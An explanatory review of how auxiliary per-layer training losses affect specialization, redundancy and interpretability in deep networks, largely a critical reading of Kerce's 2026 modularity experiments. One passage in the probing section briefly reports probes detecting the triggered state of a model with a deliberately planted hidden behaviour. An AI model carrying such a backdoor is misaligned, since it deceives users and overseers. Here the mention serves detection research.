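# How auxiliary per-layer training losses reshape the internal structure of deep networks

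## What a per-layer loss is and how it changes the gradient

A deep neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers using adjustable parameters called weights, then passes the new list, called the layer's state, to the layer above. At the top, an output head turns the last state into a prediction, such as a probability for each of a thousand image classes or for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text.

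A network is trained to reduce a loss, a number that is large when its prediction is wrong. For every weight, the training procedure computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. End-to-end training has one loss, at the output, and backpropagation (the chain rule of calculus, applied from the top layer down) computes its gradient for every weight. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should represent, so they learn whatever helps the final prediction.

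A per-layer loss specifies, at least in part, what an inner layer should compute. The engineer attaches a small extra network, called an auxiliary head, to the layer and trains it to predict something from that layer's state alone. This prediction is scored along with the network's final output. The head is usually removed after training, but its effect on the layers underneath remains. Researchers disagree about what that effect is. Some expect inner losses to make components specialize. Others expect each layer to keep only what its own loss rewards, so that the layers end up doing much the same thing. A third view is that an inner loss doesn't inherently lead to either result, and that the outcome depends on what the head has to predict and how it reads the state. This matters for AI safety because a loss at a chosen layer might put a worrying computation where people can read it or remove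 it.

Most current language models are transformers, whose layers add to the state they receive rather than replace it. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position on its own (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The state after layer k is the embedded input plus everything that layers 1 to k have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. It has the same dimensions at every depth, so an engineer can attach the same kind of head at any layer, even the model's own output head. Because addition passes a gradient back unchanged, a loss at any depth has a short path to the early layers.

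### Which losses reach which weights

Number the layers 1 to n. Write θₖ for the weights of layer k, L for the output loss, ℓₖ for the loss at layer k, and wₖ for the loss weight, a fixed number that sets how much ℓₖ counts. Training then minimizes

J = L + w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙ₋₁ℓₙ₋₁

over the layers and the auxiliary heads together. Setting every w to zero gives back end-to-end training. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) uses this form for image classifiers with a head on every hidden layer, and treats networks with only a couple of heads as special cases in which most of the terms drop out. The form is still current. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trains a language model on its ordinary next-token loss plus w times the loss of linear heads that predict chosen content from an inner state. In that work the inner target differs from the output target, which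 the general objective allows.

The state of layer k depends only on the weights of layers 1 to k. A loss attached to layer k therefore doesn't directly affect the weights of the layers above it, but its gradient reaches layer k and every layer below unless something blocks it. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) notes this for a side branch on an eight-layer convolutional network (a type of image model), where the branch's loss depends on the weights of the first four layers and on the branch's own weights.

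Under end-to-end training, then, the gradient on θₖ is just

∂L/∂θₖ.

Deep supervision adds the inner losses and lets their gradients run all the way down, so layer k receives its own loss and all those above it:

∂L/∂θₖ + wₖ ∂ℓₖ/∂θₖ + wₖ₊₁ ∂ℓₖ₊₁/∂θₖ + … + wₙ₋₁ ∂ℓₙ₋₁/∂θₖ.

Earlier layers receive gradients from more losses than later layers do. In a twelve-layer network with a head on every inner layer, layer 1 receives gradients from twelve losses and layer 12 from one.

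Local learning cuts the sum down to a single term,

wₖ ∂ℓₖ/∂θₖ,

by putting a stop-gradient between neighbouring blocks. A stop-gradient passes values forward unchanged and blocks the gradient on the way back. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, write the loss of each layer as a function of that layer applied to a stop-gradient copy of the state below. All layers still train at the same time, and only the last one supplies the model's prediction. But no layer receives any correction for having discarded something that a higher layer could have used. Nor is there a compromise left to tune, since with one term in the sum, w only rescales the size of the step.

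### Two layers worked by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has two weights, a and b. The first layer computes h₁ = a·x, and the second computes the prediction b·h₁. Suppose x = 1, the correct answer is y = 1, and the weights start at a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. Then h₁ = 1.5 and the prediction is 0.75. The output loss is ½(b·h₁ − y)². The inner head uses h₁ itself as its prediction of y, so its loss is ½(h₁ − y)².

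For the output loss, the gradient on a is the error times b times x, which is −0.25 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.125. Training therefore raises a, because the prediction is too low. The inner state is too high, so the inner loss has a positive gradient of (1.5 − 1) × 1 = +0.5, which lowers a. Under deep supervision, these opposing gradients combine to −0.125 + 0.5w.

| Arrangement | Gradient on a | First move of a | Where a and b settle |
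|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | −0.125 | up | about 1.55 and 0.64 |
| Deep supervision, w = 0.1 | −0.075 | up, more slowly | 1 and 1 |
| Deep supervision, w = 1 | +0.375 | down | 1 and 1 |
| Local learning, w = 1 | +0.5 | down | 1 and 1 |

Each step on a lowers the output loss when w is below 0.25, but raises it when w is above 0.25 in order to improve the inner guess. With a stop-gradient, the output loss does not affect the update to a at any value of w. The gradient on b is −0.375 in every row because the inner loss does not depend on the second layer.

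A loss weight of 0.25 is enough to cancel the output loss's gradient here, because the inner error is twice as large and the output gradient shrinks by half on its way through b. The loss weights alone therefore do not show which loss controls the direction of the update. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly in networks with early exits, where a prediction from an inner layer can end the computation at run time. Its "gradient dominance" is the cosine similarity between one exit's gradient and the total gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With the single weight a, no values in between are possible, and the output loss's score flips from 1 to −1 as w rises past 0.25. When Kubaty and colleagues trained all exits of an image classifier jointly from the start, exits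 in the middle of the network, rather than the last exit, aligned best with the total gradient.

As the final column of the table shows, end-to-end training stops at the first pair it reaches whose product is 1, and any such pair would do. The inner loss requires a = 1, so b must also be 1. Both losses are then zero, so the conflict between them was temporary, but the second layer now only multiplies by one. The conflict ends because the first layer in this toy model can do the whole task alone. Where an early layer cannot, the two losses may conflict until the end of training.

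The head also affects the inner gradient. Suppose it multiplies h₁ by a trainable number c to produce its guess. At c = 2/3 the guess is exactly right and the inner gradient on a is zero, so adjusting the head alone can satisfy the inner loss without changing the layer.

### Why engineers first added inner losses

In 2013 and 2014 it was unclear how to train networks much deeper than the ones then in use. A gradient is multiplied at each layer it passes through, so over many layers it can shrink to almost nothing or blow up. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets* (2014), Lee, Xie and colleagues proposed giving each hidden layer a classifier with a "companion" loss on the same labels as the output. They wanted to send a gradient directly to the early layers and make the features there more useful for telling classes apart.

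Lee and colleagues also worried that seeking class-separating features at every hidden layer could harm the final prediction, so their objective includes two safeguards. Each companion term drops out once the hidden classifier's loss falls to a threshold, and its weight can also decay during training. On their benchmarks, they found lower test error, faster convergence and no sign of this harm. They supported the method with a short lemma showing that if a hidden layer meets its threshold, the layers above can meet theirs by copying its state upward unchanged. They offered this as reassurance that a good solution for the inner losses is also available to the output. But a network that does this has upper layers that do nothing, which is also how the toy example ended up.

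The same year, Google's 22-layer image classifier GoogLeNet used two auxiliary classifiers, each with a loss weight of 0.3, and discarded them after training. The motive was again to get useful gradients into the lower layers. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues tested this explanation on GoogLeNet's successors in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). Networks with and without an auxiliary classifier trained almost identically until both reached high accuracy. Near the end of training, the network with the auxiliary classifier pulled ahead and reached a slightly higher plateau. Removing the lower of the two auxiliary classifiers did not harm final quality. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the original explanation was "most likely misplaced" and that the auxiliary classifiers act as a regularizer, which curbs overfitting.

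The first half of that conclusion rests on a direct comparison. The second half is more of a guess, based on the main classifier improving when the auxiliary branch contains batch normalization or dropout, two techniques that can themselves regularize. That result fits the idea but doesn't test it against other explanations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that the auxiliary branch of Inception v3, a later model in the family, was slightly ahead of the main one during training.

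*Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers directly to hidden layers can lower the performance of very deep convolutional networks. In a retrospective talk, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) keep both early explanations of why inner losses help, saying that they regularize relatively shallow networks and relieve vanishing gradients in deeper ones. They also list later methods, including batch normalization and residual connections, which gave engineers other ways to train deep networks. This may be why Szegedy and colleagues saw no early speed-up. It also makes gradient flow a weaker reason to add an inner loss today than the loss's effect on what the inner states contain.

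### Tools for looking inside

Researchers most often use a linear probe to find out what an inner loss has done to a layer's state. Alain and Bengio introduced the probe as a linear classifier that learns to predict a label from one layer's state, with the gradient blocked so that training the probe doesn't change the network. A probe is therefore an auxiliary head behind a stop-gradient, and without the stop-gradient its loss would train the network too.

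Their results provide a baseline for any claim that per-layer losses make layers readable. In ResNet-50, an image classifier whose only loss is at the output, the error of probes for the image class fell from 94 percent after the first residual block to 31 percent after the sixteenth, rising slightly only once along the way. By information theory, the later states cannot contain more information about the class than the earlier ones, since each is computed from the one before. The error falls because the later states represent that information in a form that is easier to decode linearly, which is what a probe measures.

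A high probe score has several possible explanations. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error fall from 8 percent to 2 percent across the layers of an untrained network. Barez and colleagues describe a common check, which is to fit a second probe to random labels and see how much better the real one does. Passing this check shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, then confirming them by intervening on the network. A low score proves even less, and *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence of absence because the property may be in the state in a form that no linear classifier can detect. Knowing that information is present can still be useful, for instance as an alarm. Barez and colleagues cite simple probes that almost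 perfectly recognized the triggered state of a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour (an AUROC above 99 percent, where 50 is chance).

In a model with per-layer losses, a head trained with the network may have co-adapted with it, so the head's accuracy is not a fair measure of decodability. Dingeto therefore reports decodability only from independently fitted probes.

The logit lens applies the model's own output head to an inner state, without any fitting, and lists the top-ranked tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that in a residual stream this amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. But an inner state may not be in the format the output head normally receives. The same paper found the logit lens systematically biased toward some vocabulary items until the very end of the network. To correct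 this, it proposed the tuned lens, which adds a small learned translation for each layer. In early layers the raw readings may be close to noise. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found them dominated by tokens outside the thousand most frequent, most likely just because those tokens make up most of the vocabulary. Even a clean reading shows only which tokens rank highest at that layer. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a token that ranks first at layer 10 and that later layers then overwrite, and adds that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

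If the auxiliary head is the model's own output head, training pushes inner states into exactly the format that the logit lens reads. Clearer logit-lens readings after training are a direct result of this loss, so they are not independent evidence that the computation has moved between layers.

Researchers use ablation to test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. They switch the component off, or replace its activity with a reference value from another input, and measure how the behaviour changes. If it degrades, the component was necessary. To test whether the component is sufficient, they leave it intact and corrupt everything else. Barez and colleagues observe that a set of components is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. Erasing one piece of information may also damage others, so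 the behaviour can degrade for a reason unrelated to the information being tested. If the behaviour doesn't degrade, another component may have compensated for the missing one.

### Two kinds of specialization, two kinds of redundancy

Layer specialization means that different layers do different jobs. Sakamoto and Sato call this layer-role differentiation, and they look for it by tracking how strongly each layer's state depends on the input and on the label.

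Head specialization concerns attention heads, which are unrelated to auxiliary heads despite the shared name. A transformer's attention module has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A head is specialized if ablating it hurts performance on one task and leaves others mostly unaffected. The standard example of distinct roles is a pair of heads that continues a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about B. A head in the second layer, the induction head, uses that information to find C. Barez and colleagues report that ablation confirms the role of induction heads in such models.

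Layer specialization and head specialization can each occur without the other. A layer can have a clear job that its attention heads share interchangeably, and sharply specialized heads can be scattered across many layers that have no distinct role.

The two kinds of redundancy are easy to confuse because both first show up when someone ablates a component and little changes. In backup redundancy, the component was doing real work, and others made up for it once it was gone, which is called self-repair. In layer redundancy, the layer was barely changing the state or the prediction even before the ablation. The second layer of the toy network is redundant in this way once b has reached 1. Alain and Bengio built a larger example, a 128-layer network with a connection that bypassed its first half. It trained successfully, but their probes found no useful signal passing through the bypassed half,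 although its weights were not zero.

An experimenter can tell an idle layer from a component with backups by measuring how much it contributes while the network is intact, then ablating it together with its suspected backups. A component with backups contributes a good deal, and the damage appears when all of them are removed at once, whereas an idle layer contributes little from the start. Engineers can skip an idle layer to save computation, but a backup can preserve a dangerous ability after someone has deleted the part that seemed to produce it.

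## The case that per-layer losses make components specialize

Researchers who study transformers' internals often find an attention head that looks responsible for some behaviour, switch it off, and see almost no change. A common reason is that other components compensate for the missing head, which is called self-repair or the Hydra effect. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) traces this redundancy to the training loss. Kerce argues that a loss at every depth gives a network a reason to keep its computations in separate places, which a single loss at the output does not. Kerce tested the idea on two small language models that differ only in whether their inner layers have losses.

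### The argument from deferred computation

Suppose a model is continuing a story that has already mentioned "Maple Street" and must capitalize "Maple" again. The output loss is the same whether the first layer or the last raises the probability of the capitalized form, so end-to-end training allows early layers to leave the prediction wrong and later ones to correct it. Kerce argues that this deferral creates redundant pathways in which several layers perform similar functions, and that a loss at each depth would instead put every layer under "direct pressure to contribute distinctly".

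The pressure against delay follows from Kerce's objective. The model has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and training minimizes

J = L + 0.1 × (1/6 ℓ₀ + 2/6 ℓ₁ + 3/6 ℓ₂ + 4/6 ℓ₃ + 5/6 ℓ₄),

where L is the output loss and ℓₖ is the next-token loss computed from the state after layer k. The fractions add up to 2.5, so the five inner losses have a combined weight of 0.25, against 1 for the output loss.

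Suppose the correction to "Maple" lowers the loss on that token from 2 to 0.5. If layer 5 makes the correction, all five inner losses are still 2, and they add 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the objective. If layer 0 makes it, they add only 0.125. Making the correction in the last layer instead of the first therefore adds 0.375 to the objective, whereas under end-to-end training it adds nothing. Most of that increase comes from the upper layers. Moving the correction from layer 4 to layer 5 adds 0.125, compared with 0.025 for moving it from layer 0 to layer 1.

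The inner losses therefore discourage delay, but it is less clear that they discourage duplication. For example, a backup in layer 3 might act only when a certain head in layer 2 is missing. The backup changes none of the six losses while the network is intact, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes it. Delay can also occur without duplication, as in a network that leaves all its work to the last layer.

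Kerce attributes the redundant representations in standard training to gradient starvation, in which the gradient for alternative features vanishes once a few dominant features have reduced the loss. Kerce expects losses at each depth to counteract this. But if alternative features get no gradient, backups should be harder to learn. The claim that deferral leads to backups is therefore a conjecture, and the case for it depends on the experiment.

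### The two models

Kerce's two models each have six attention heads per layer and a 384-dimensional state. Both were trained on grade-school instructional text. They differ from the usual transformer in two ways, each intended to make specialization easier.

The first is a split residual stream. A token stream holds each token's embedding and stays frozen through every layer. A context stream starts at zero and collects the outputs of the attention modules and multi-layer perceptrons. Layers read the sum of the two but write only to the context stream. Kerce reasons that a frozen stream leaves less room for backup pathways, because no layer can store anything in it.

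The second is gated attention. Each head's output passes through a learned gate whose value, between 0 and 1, depends on the position doing the attending. A gate near 0 shuts the head off at that position. Kerce expects gating to encourage heads to act selectively, where otherwise each might add a little at every position.

Each layer's auxiliary head is the model's own output head, applied after normalization. The objective contains no stop-gradient, so this is deep supervision. The control model has the same split stream, gates, data and training settings, but only the output loss. This is a good design for isolating the effect of the per-layer losses, since they are the only intended difference. However, Kerce does not report repeated training runs, so some of the difference between the two models could be ordinary variation between runs.

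### Earlier predictions

Kerce first measured how early each model settles on its prediction. For 10,000 token predictions, Kerce applied the output head to the state after every layer and recorded the depth from which the top-ranked token no longer changed. With per-layer losses, 26 percent of predictions settled in layers 0–1, compared with 5 percent in the control. Another 26 percent settled at depths 5–6, compared with 42 percent in the control. Kerce takes the control's late settling as a sign of deferral.

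These results come from the logit lens, though, and the inner losses directly trained only one of the two models to do well on that measure. The control may have encoded the answer just as early in a different format, which a tuned lens might have detected.

The deepest category is also puzzling, because it includes a depth of 6 in a model whose last layer is number 5. Kerce uses 6 for predictions that never stabilize, but the stated definition rules these out, since the prediction at layer 5 always matches itself. According to a note on the code, the program compares each layer's prediction with the true next token when that is available, instead of with the model's final prediction. Depth 6 may therefore mean that the model never predicted the token correctly, in which case the comparison mixes how early a model reaches its prediction with how often it is correct.

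Kerce also grouped the predictions by 163 features of how the model processed them. The model with per-layer losses produced groups with more distinct profiles. Predictions in a group of section headings settled early, while those in a group of pronouns and their antecedents settled late. But 91 of the 163 features depend on the same layer-by-layer readings, so the sharper grouping isn't separate evidence of specialization.

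### Larger effects from ablation

The ablation experiments test specialization more directly. Kerce used attention patterns to pick out two pairs of heads in layer 5. The "entity" heads attend to mentions of people and things, and the "anchor" heads attend to syntactic landmarks. Kerce then set the output of a pair to zero and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the capitalization task, the correct answer is the form of a word that the context has established. In the gender task, it is the right pronoun. The Winograd task uses sentences in which only world knowledge reveals what a pronoun refers to.

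| Task | Cases | Heads ablated | Change with per-layer losses (points) | Change in control (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | Entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

A negative number means that the heads helped performance. The positive Winograd figures mean that the entity heads slightly hurt performance, perhaps because they track entities by surface cues that conflict with the reasoning the task needs.

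Kerce puts as much weight on the spread of the Winograd results as on their average. Across the 50 cases, the standard deviation of the effect of ablation was 6.32 points with per-layer losses and 0.63 points in the control. Kerce interprets the wide spread as showing which cases depend on the ablated heads, and the narrow spread in the control as the result of self-repair, which hides this dependence by pulling every effect towards zero.

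Kerce could also adjust capitalization smoothly by scaling the entity heads' attention from zero to 1.5 times its normal strength, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. If this carried over to larger models, an operator could turn down a head that implements an unwanted behaviour without retraining the model. Kerce adds that the control may be more robust because its routing is more entangled, so making a model easier to adjust could also make it less robust.

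### Small samples and missing baselines

The capitalization task has only eight cases, so one or two unusual ones can move its average by several points. The ratio of 23 on the Winograd task is the weakest of the three, even though that task has the most cases. The 95 percent intervals both include zero, running from −0.38 to 3.12 points for the model with per-layer losses and from −0.12 to 0.23 for the control. Because the control's average is nearly zero, dividing by it can give almost any number.

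The difference in spread is harder to dismiss as sampling noise, since the standard deviations differ tenfold over 50 cases. It is less clear what the difference means, because Kerce reports neither the probabilities before ablation nor the models' validation losses. If the control gave the correct Winograd answer a probability of 1 percent, ablation could lower it by at most 1 point, while a probability of 40 percent could fall much further. The control's narrow spread might then reflect low confidence on these sentences rather than self-repair.

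In a companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) suppressed attention heads that track word position and measured how strongly the model still preferred a sensible referent for a pronoun to a distractor. In the design they favour, the preference score fell by 86 percent, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, which they call a minimal impact. In a more constrained design, where they call the damage catastrophic, it fell by 66 percent, from 0.0201 to 0.0068. The favoured design had the smaller absolute drop but lost a larger share of its preference because its score was lower to begin with.

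Kerce's results are also inconsistent about how much ablating the entity heads affects capitalization. A heatmap shows effects of −2.7 points with per-layer losses and −0.7 in the control, rather than the −11.4 and −2.1 reported elsewhere. Kerce does not explain the difference. Both versions show a larger drop with per-layer losses, but the heatmap's effects are much smaller and their ratio is about 4.

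### Matching heads between two networks

Kerce's table reports the results of ablating the same heads in both models, with heads 4 and 5 of the last layer as the entity pair and heads 2 and 3 as the anchor pair. But head numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, wouldn't change what the network computes. A different head, possibly in another layer, may learn in the next run what head 4 learned in this one.

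In their companion paper, Kerce and Fox looked for heads that attend most strongly to the correct antecedent of a pronoun. In their separated-stream model, head 3 of layer 4 did so in 48.3 percent of cases. A standard transformer's best head, in layer 1, reached 46.9 percent, but the figure for its head 3 of layer 4 was only 6.9 percent. Comparing only the heads at that position would wrongly suggest that the standard model lacked such a specialist.

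The heatmap suggests that something similar happened in Kerce's experiment. In the control, ablating the pair of "entity" heads lowered performance on the gender task by 3.3 points, a larger effect than ablating the same pair had on any task in the model with per-layer losses. Kerce describes the control's pattern as smeared because these heads affect gender more than capitalization, but the "entity" label may not fit them. Ignoring the signs of the effects, gender accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 points that the control's pair produced across the three tasks. With per-layer losses, the pair's largest effect, on capitalization, accounts for 2.7 of 4.0. By this rough measure, the control's pair is more specialized.

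That comparison uses too few cases to establish which model specializes more, but it does show that ablation can have large, selective effects in the control. A fairer test would be to identify the heads that matter most to each task in each model separately, then measure their effects on a different set of cases.

### Why the last layer is an awkward place to test this

All the ablated heads are in layer 5, the last layer, so neither model has a later layer that could compensate for them. The experiment therefore cannot show that per-layer losses stop later layers from acting as backups, which is the kind of redundancy that Kerce's argument about deferral most naturally predicts. The only components after these heads are the same layer's multi-layer perceptron, which could react to the missing input, the final normalization, which could rescale what remains, and the output head.

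A small effect in the control could therefore mean that the last perceptron compensates, that earlier layers have already written the same information into the context stream, or that these heads contribute little to the tasks. Kerce does not report the heads' contributions in the intact model or the effect of ablating them together with suspected backups, so the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

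The ablated heads are in layer 5, and none of the five inner losses reaches that layer's weights, because all of them come from the layers below it. Those heads learned from the output loss alone, as in the control. The inner losses could have changed them only indirectly, by changing the states layer 5 receives or the output head that all the layers share. The direct pressure in Kerce's argument applies to layers 0 to 4, which the reported ablations did not test.

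The inner losses could still have a strong indirect influence. Perhaps they lead early layers to handle easy tokens, so the last layer's heads concentrate on words that depend on wider context. When Kerce grouped about 50,000 tokens by how they were processed, the earliest to settle included fixed phrases and dialogue punctuation, while the latest included many context-dependent words. This is consistent with the idea but doesn't test it. Running the same ablations at every depth would show whether heads also become more specialized in the layers that the inner losses train directly.

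### Specialization without inner losses

Kerce's control model also has the split stream and the gates, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference between the two models. But the architecture may be necessary for the losses to work. Kerce describes per-layer losses as a signal that exposes modularity "if the architecture permits it".

Other work on the same family of models has obtained specialization from architecture alone. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) include per-layer losses only as an optional extension and leave them out of their main experiments, so their results are not evidence for or against an effect of those losses. The benefit they expect from the losses is also more modest than Kerce's. They expect that the output head could decode each layer's state into vocabulary, which might make the computation easier to follow, but they do not suggest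 that the losses would remove backups.

The study varied the number of attention heads and how freely they can mix their outputs. It scored specialization by how much the heads' average attention patterns differ, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. When the number of heads per layer increased from 4 to 16 at the same total width, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.85 and the validation loss fell slightly, from 2.86 to 2.80. The score does not establish the kind of specialization that ablation tests for, because two heads can attend to different words and still be able to replace each other.

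Restricting the mixing between heads raised validation loss. The increase was 2.5 percent when each head's values could reach the others only through single numerical weights, and 7.9 percent with complete isolation in both the attention modules and the perceptrons. Kerce's experiment has no corresponding figure for per-layer losses, so we can't say whether they produce specialization with a smaller increase in validation loss.

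One result from the companion paper is easier to reconcile with Kerce's claim. Kerce and Fox also trained a model with a frozen token stream but ordinary mixing between heads, which is close to Kerce's control except for the gates. They report that freezing the stream did not produce specialization by itself, so inner losses could be contributing to specialization in that setting.

To find out, one would train four models, one for each combination of split or unsplit stream and with or without per-layer losses. *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) uses this design, but instead of specialization it measures how many independent directions of change in an inner state appreciably affect the predicted token probabilities. This number matters because many methods for steering a model, or erasing a concept from it, push its state along a chosen straight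 line. If few directions affect the prediction, such a push can raise the probability of unintended tokens.

In the standard single-stream model, the effective number of directions at intermediate layers was 8 out of 516. Splitting the stream raised it by as much as 22, even without per-layer losses. Adding per-layer losses also raised it, but by less. The architecture therefore mattered more than the losses for this one property, which makes a model easier to control. We can't tell from this result which change would do more for ablation effects.

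Kerce acknowledges that the modularity experiment does not establish the same effect in a standard transformer. Larger models may develop compensation that per-layer losses cannot prevent, or they may respond to the losses better than small ones do. The training text was also much simpler than web text. Kerce did not compare the method with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a trained model's states into more interpretable features.

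A training loss can also target independence directly. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) builds a transformer from units whose values lie between 0 and 1, and adds a penalty when different units are active together. Without the penalty, a few units supplied each concept to many others, so editing a concept meant altering every copy of it. With the penalty, a concept that had been spread across 562 units became a single unit that Oskin could edit, and the model's overall quality did not drop. Kerce's inner losses have no comparable term, so they reward a layer for predicting the next token well even if another layer does the same work. Oskin's approach may handle unfamiliar combinations of concepts less well, because its units cannot share building blocks, but Oskin has not yet measured this.

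## The case that local losses make layers short-sighted and alike

Kerce's objective rewards an early layer for getting the prediction right as soon as it can. Other researchers think this is a problem because it rewards a layer for keeping information that helps it predict the final answer from its own state, but not for keeping information that only a deeper layer could use. If they are right, the early layers discard too much, the later ones have little information left to use, and much of the network ends up doing the same job.

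Most of the evidence comes from local learning, where the effect should be strongest because a stop-gradient at each boundary prevents later losses from correcting earlier layers.

### Training without feedback from above

Engineers took up local learning to save memory and time, not to change what layers represent. Backpropagation normally keeps every layer's activations in memory until the gradient returns, and the early layers have to wait for that gradient before they can update. Training blocks of layers on their own losses avoids both the storage and the wait, but this is useful only if the finished network is still accurate.

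Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, trained image classifiers one layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linear heads were enough to beat AlexNet, an early deep classifier. With one or two hidden layers in each head, an 11-layer network matched its end-to-end counterpart. They also replaced pooling, the usual way of shrinking an image between layers, with a reversible rearrangement of the values, because pooling strongly encourages loss of information.

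*Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs for Synchronous and Asynchronous Distributed Learning* (2021) trains all the blocks at the same time. Decoupled greedy learning uses no signal from the layers above, whereas an earlier method used small networks to predict the gradient those layers would send down.

In *Parallel Training of Deep Networks with Local Updates*, Laskin, Metz and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer language model with 6 million parameters using local updates. Given enough parallel hardware, the local methods reached a moderate loss about four times faster than backpropagation, but none matched backpropagation's lowest loss within the training budget. The researchers suspected that greedy updates force layers to learn features relevant only to their own objective. Their experiments with image networks gave this some support. The locally trained networks were worse at memorizing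 random labels, which suggests that they used less of their capacity, and the greediest ones had fewer edge detectors in their first layer.

### How an early layer can lose what later layers need

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) measured how test error grows as a network is split into more locally trained blocks. They used ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. End-to-end training gave a test error of 7.37 percent. Training each block with its own linear classifier gave an error of 10.30 percent for two blocks and 24.59 percent for sixteen.

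Their explanation uses mutual information, written I(h, y), which measures how much knowing a state h reduces uncertainty about the label y. This amount cannot grow from one layer to the next, so no later layer can recover information about the label that an early block has dropped. An early block is also small and has a simple head, so it cannot use every clue in the image. Some clues help only after further processing. Discarding these does not raise the block's own loss, and may free capacity for clues it can use immediately. End-to-end training avoids this because the loss is computed after the whole network, so its gradient trains the early layers to keep clues that the later ones can use.

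Sakamoto and Sato show the loss of information in a small example. The inputs are points in a plane. One class lies on a circle of radius 3, mostly on the right, and the other on a circle of radius 1, mostly on the left. Distance from the centre separates them perfectly, but a linear head cannot compute distance. It can only use the fact that one class tends to be further right. The vertical coordinate doesn't help the head, since both classes are symmetric about the horizontal axis, so the usual penalty on large weights shrinks that coordinate towards zero.

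The point (−0.9, 2.86) on the large circle and the point (−0.9, 0.44) on the small circle coincide once the vertical coordinate is gone. A deeper layer that could have computed distance can no longer tell them apart. In this example, the head makes the coordinate useless and the weight penalty removes it, so the loss of information depends on both.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same thing in real networks. They estimated I(h, x) by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from each state, and I(h, y) by training a new convolutional network to predict the label from each state. In the end-to-end network, label information stayed constant through all the layers while image information declined gradually. In the locally trained networks, both dropped within the first few blocks.

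They repeated the test on composite images, each with a handwritten digit at one of 64 positions on a photograph. A network could learn to classify the digit, the background or the position, which made the other two irrelevant. End-to-end training preserved information about whichever label the network was learning, while training in four local blocks usually preserved less of it.

These are estimates of what a decoder of a certain size can recover. Sakamoto and Sato point out that mutual information between a network's input and its states can be infinite, and is hard to estimate when the states have many dimensions. A state made of exact real numbers could in principle encode the whole image in its later decimal places. The safer claim is that a new network trained on the state could no longer use the information, which for the layers above is nearly the same as the information being lost.

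### Early features that need correction from above

An early layer may also keep plenty of information and still learn slightly wrong features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that joint training repairs such features and that layer-by-layer training cannot. Their networks square their inputs at each layer, so each additional layer doubles the degree of the polynomial that the network can represent. One of their examples is the target

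x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²],

where α is small, say 0.1. The lower of two trainable layers can only produce polynomials of degree 4. It should learn x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ and leave the bracket, which has degree 8, to the upper layer. But if it trains alone, its best fit to the whole target may be

(x₁² + αx₃²)² + (x₂² + αx₄²)².

The extra αx₃² and αx₄² terms crudely approximate the part that the layer cannot represent. They reduce the layer's error now but contaminate the features it passes on.

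Suppose the upper layer now trains as well. It builds its version of the bracket from the contaminated features, but because α multiplies the bracket, the resulting term is off by only about α², or 0.01. The upper layer then supplies most of what the lower layer was approximating. If the lower layer is still training, the contamination in its best fit drops from 0.1 to about 0.01. The cleaner features let the upper layer improve again, and the error keeps shrinking. If the lower layer is frozen or behind a stop-gradient, the contamination stays at 0.1.

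Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of ordinary gradient training learns a class of such functions efficiently to any accuracy. The proof relies on the restrictive conditions that the inputs have a distribution similar to a Gaussian, the target has the same structure as the network, and each deeper level of the target contributes much less than the one before it. They defend the last condition with results on CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers already classifies over 75 percent of images correctly and going from depth seven to eight adds less than 1 percent.

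The paper proves that several other learners are inefficient on these functions, including all kernel methods (which fit a function using fixed similarities between examples). For layer-wise training, it states only a belief, without proof, that the method would not succeed. Its definition of layer-wise training also excludes methods that attach deep auxiliary networks, which it counts as a form of hierarchical learning. The argument therefore applies better to a linear head than to one with several layers.

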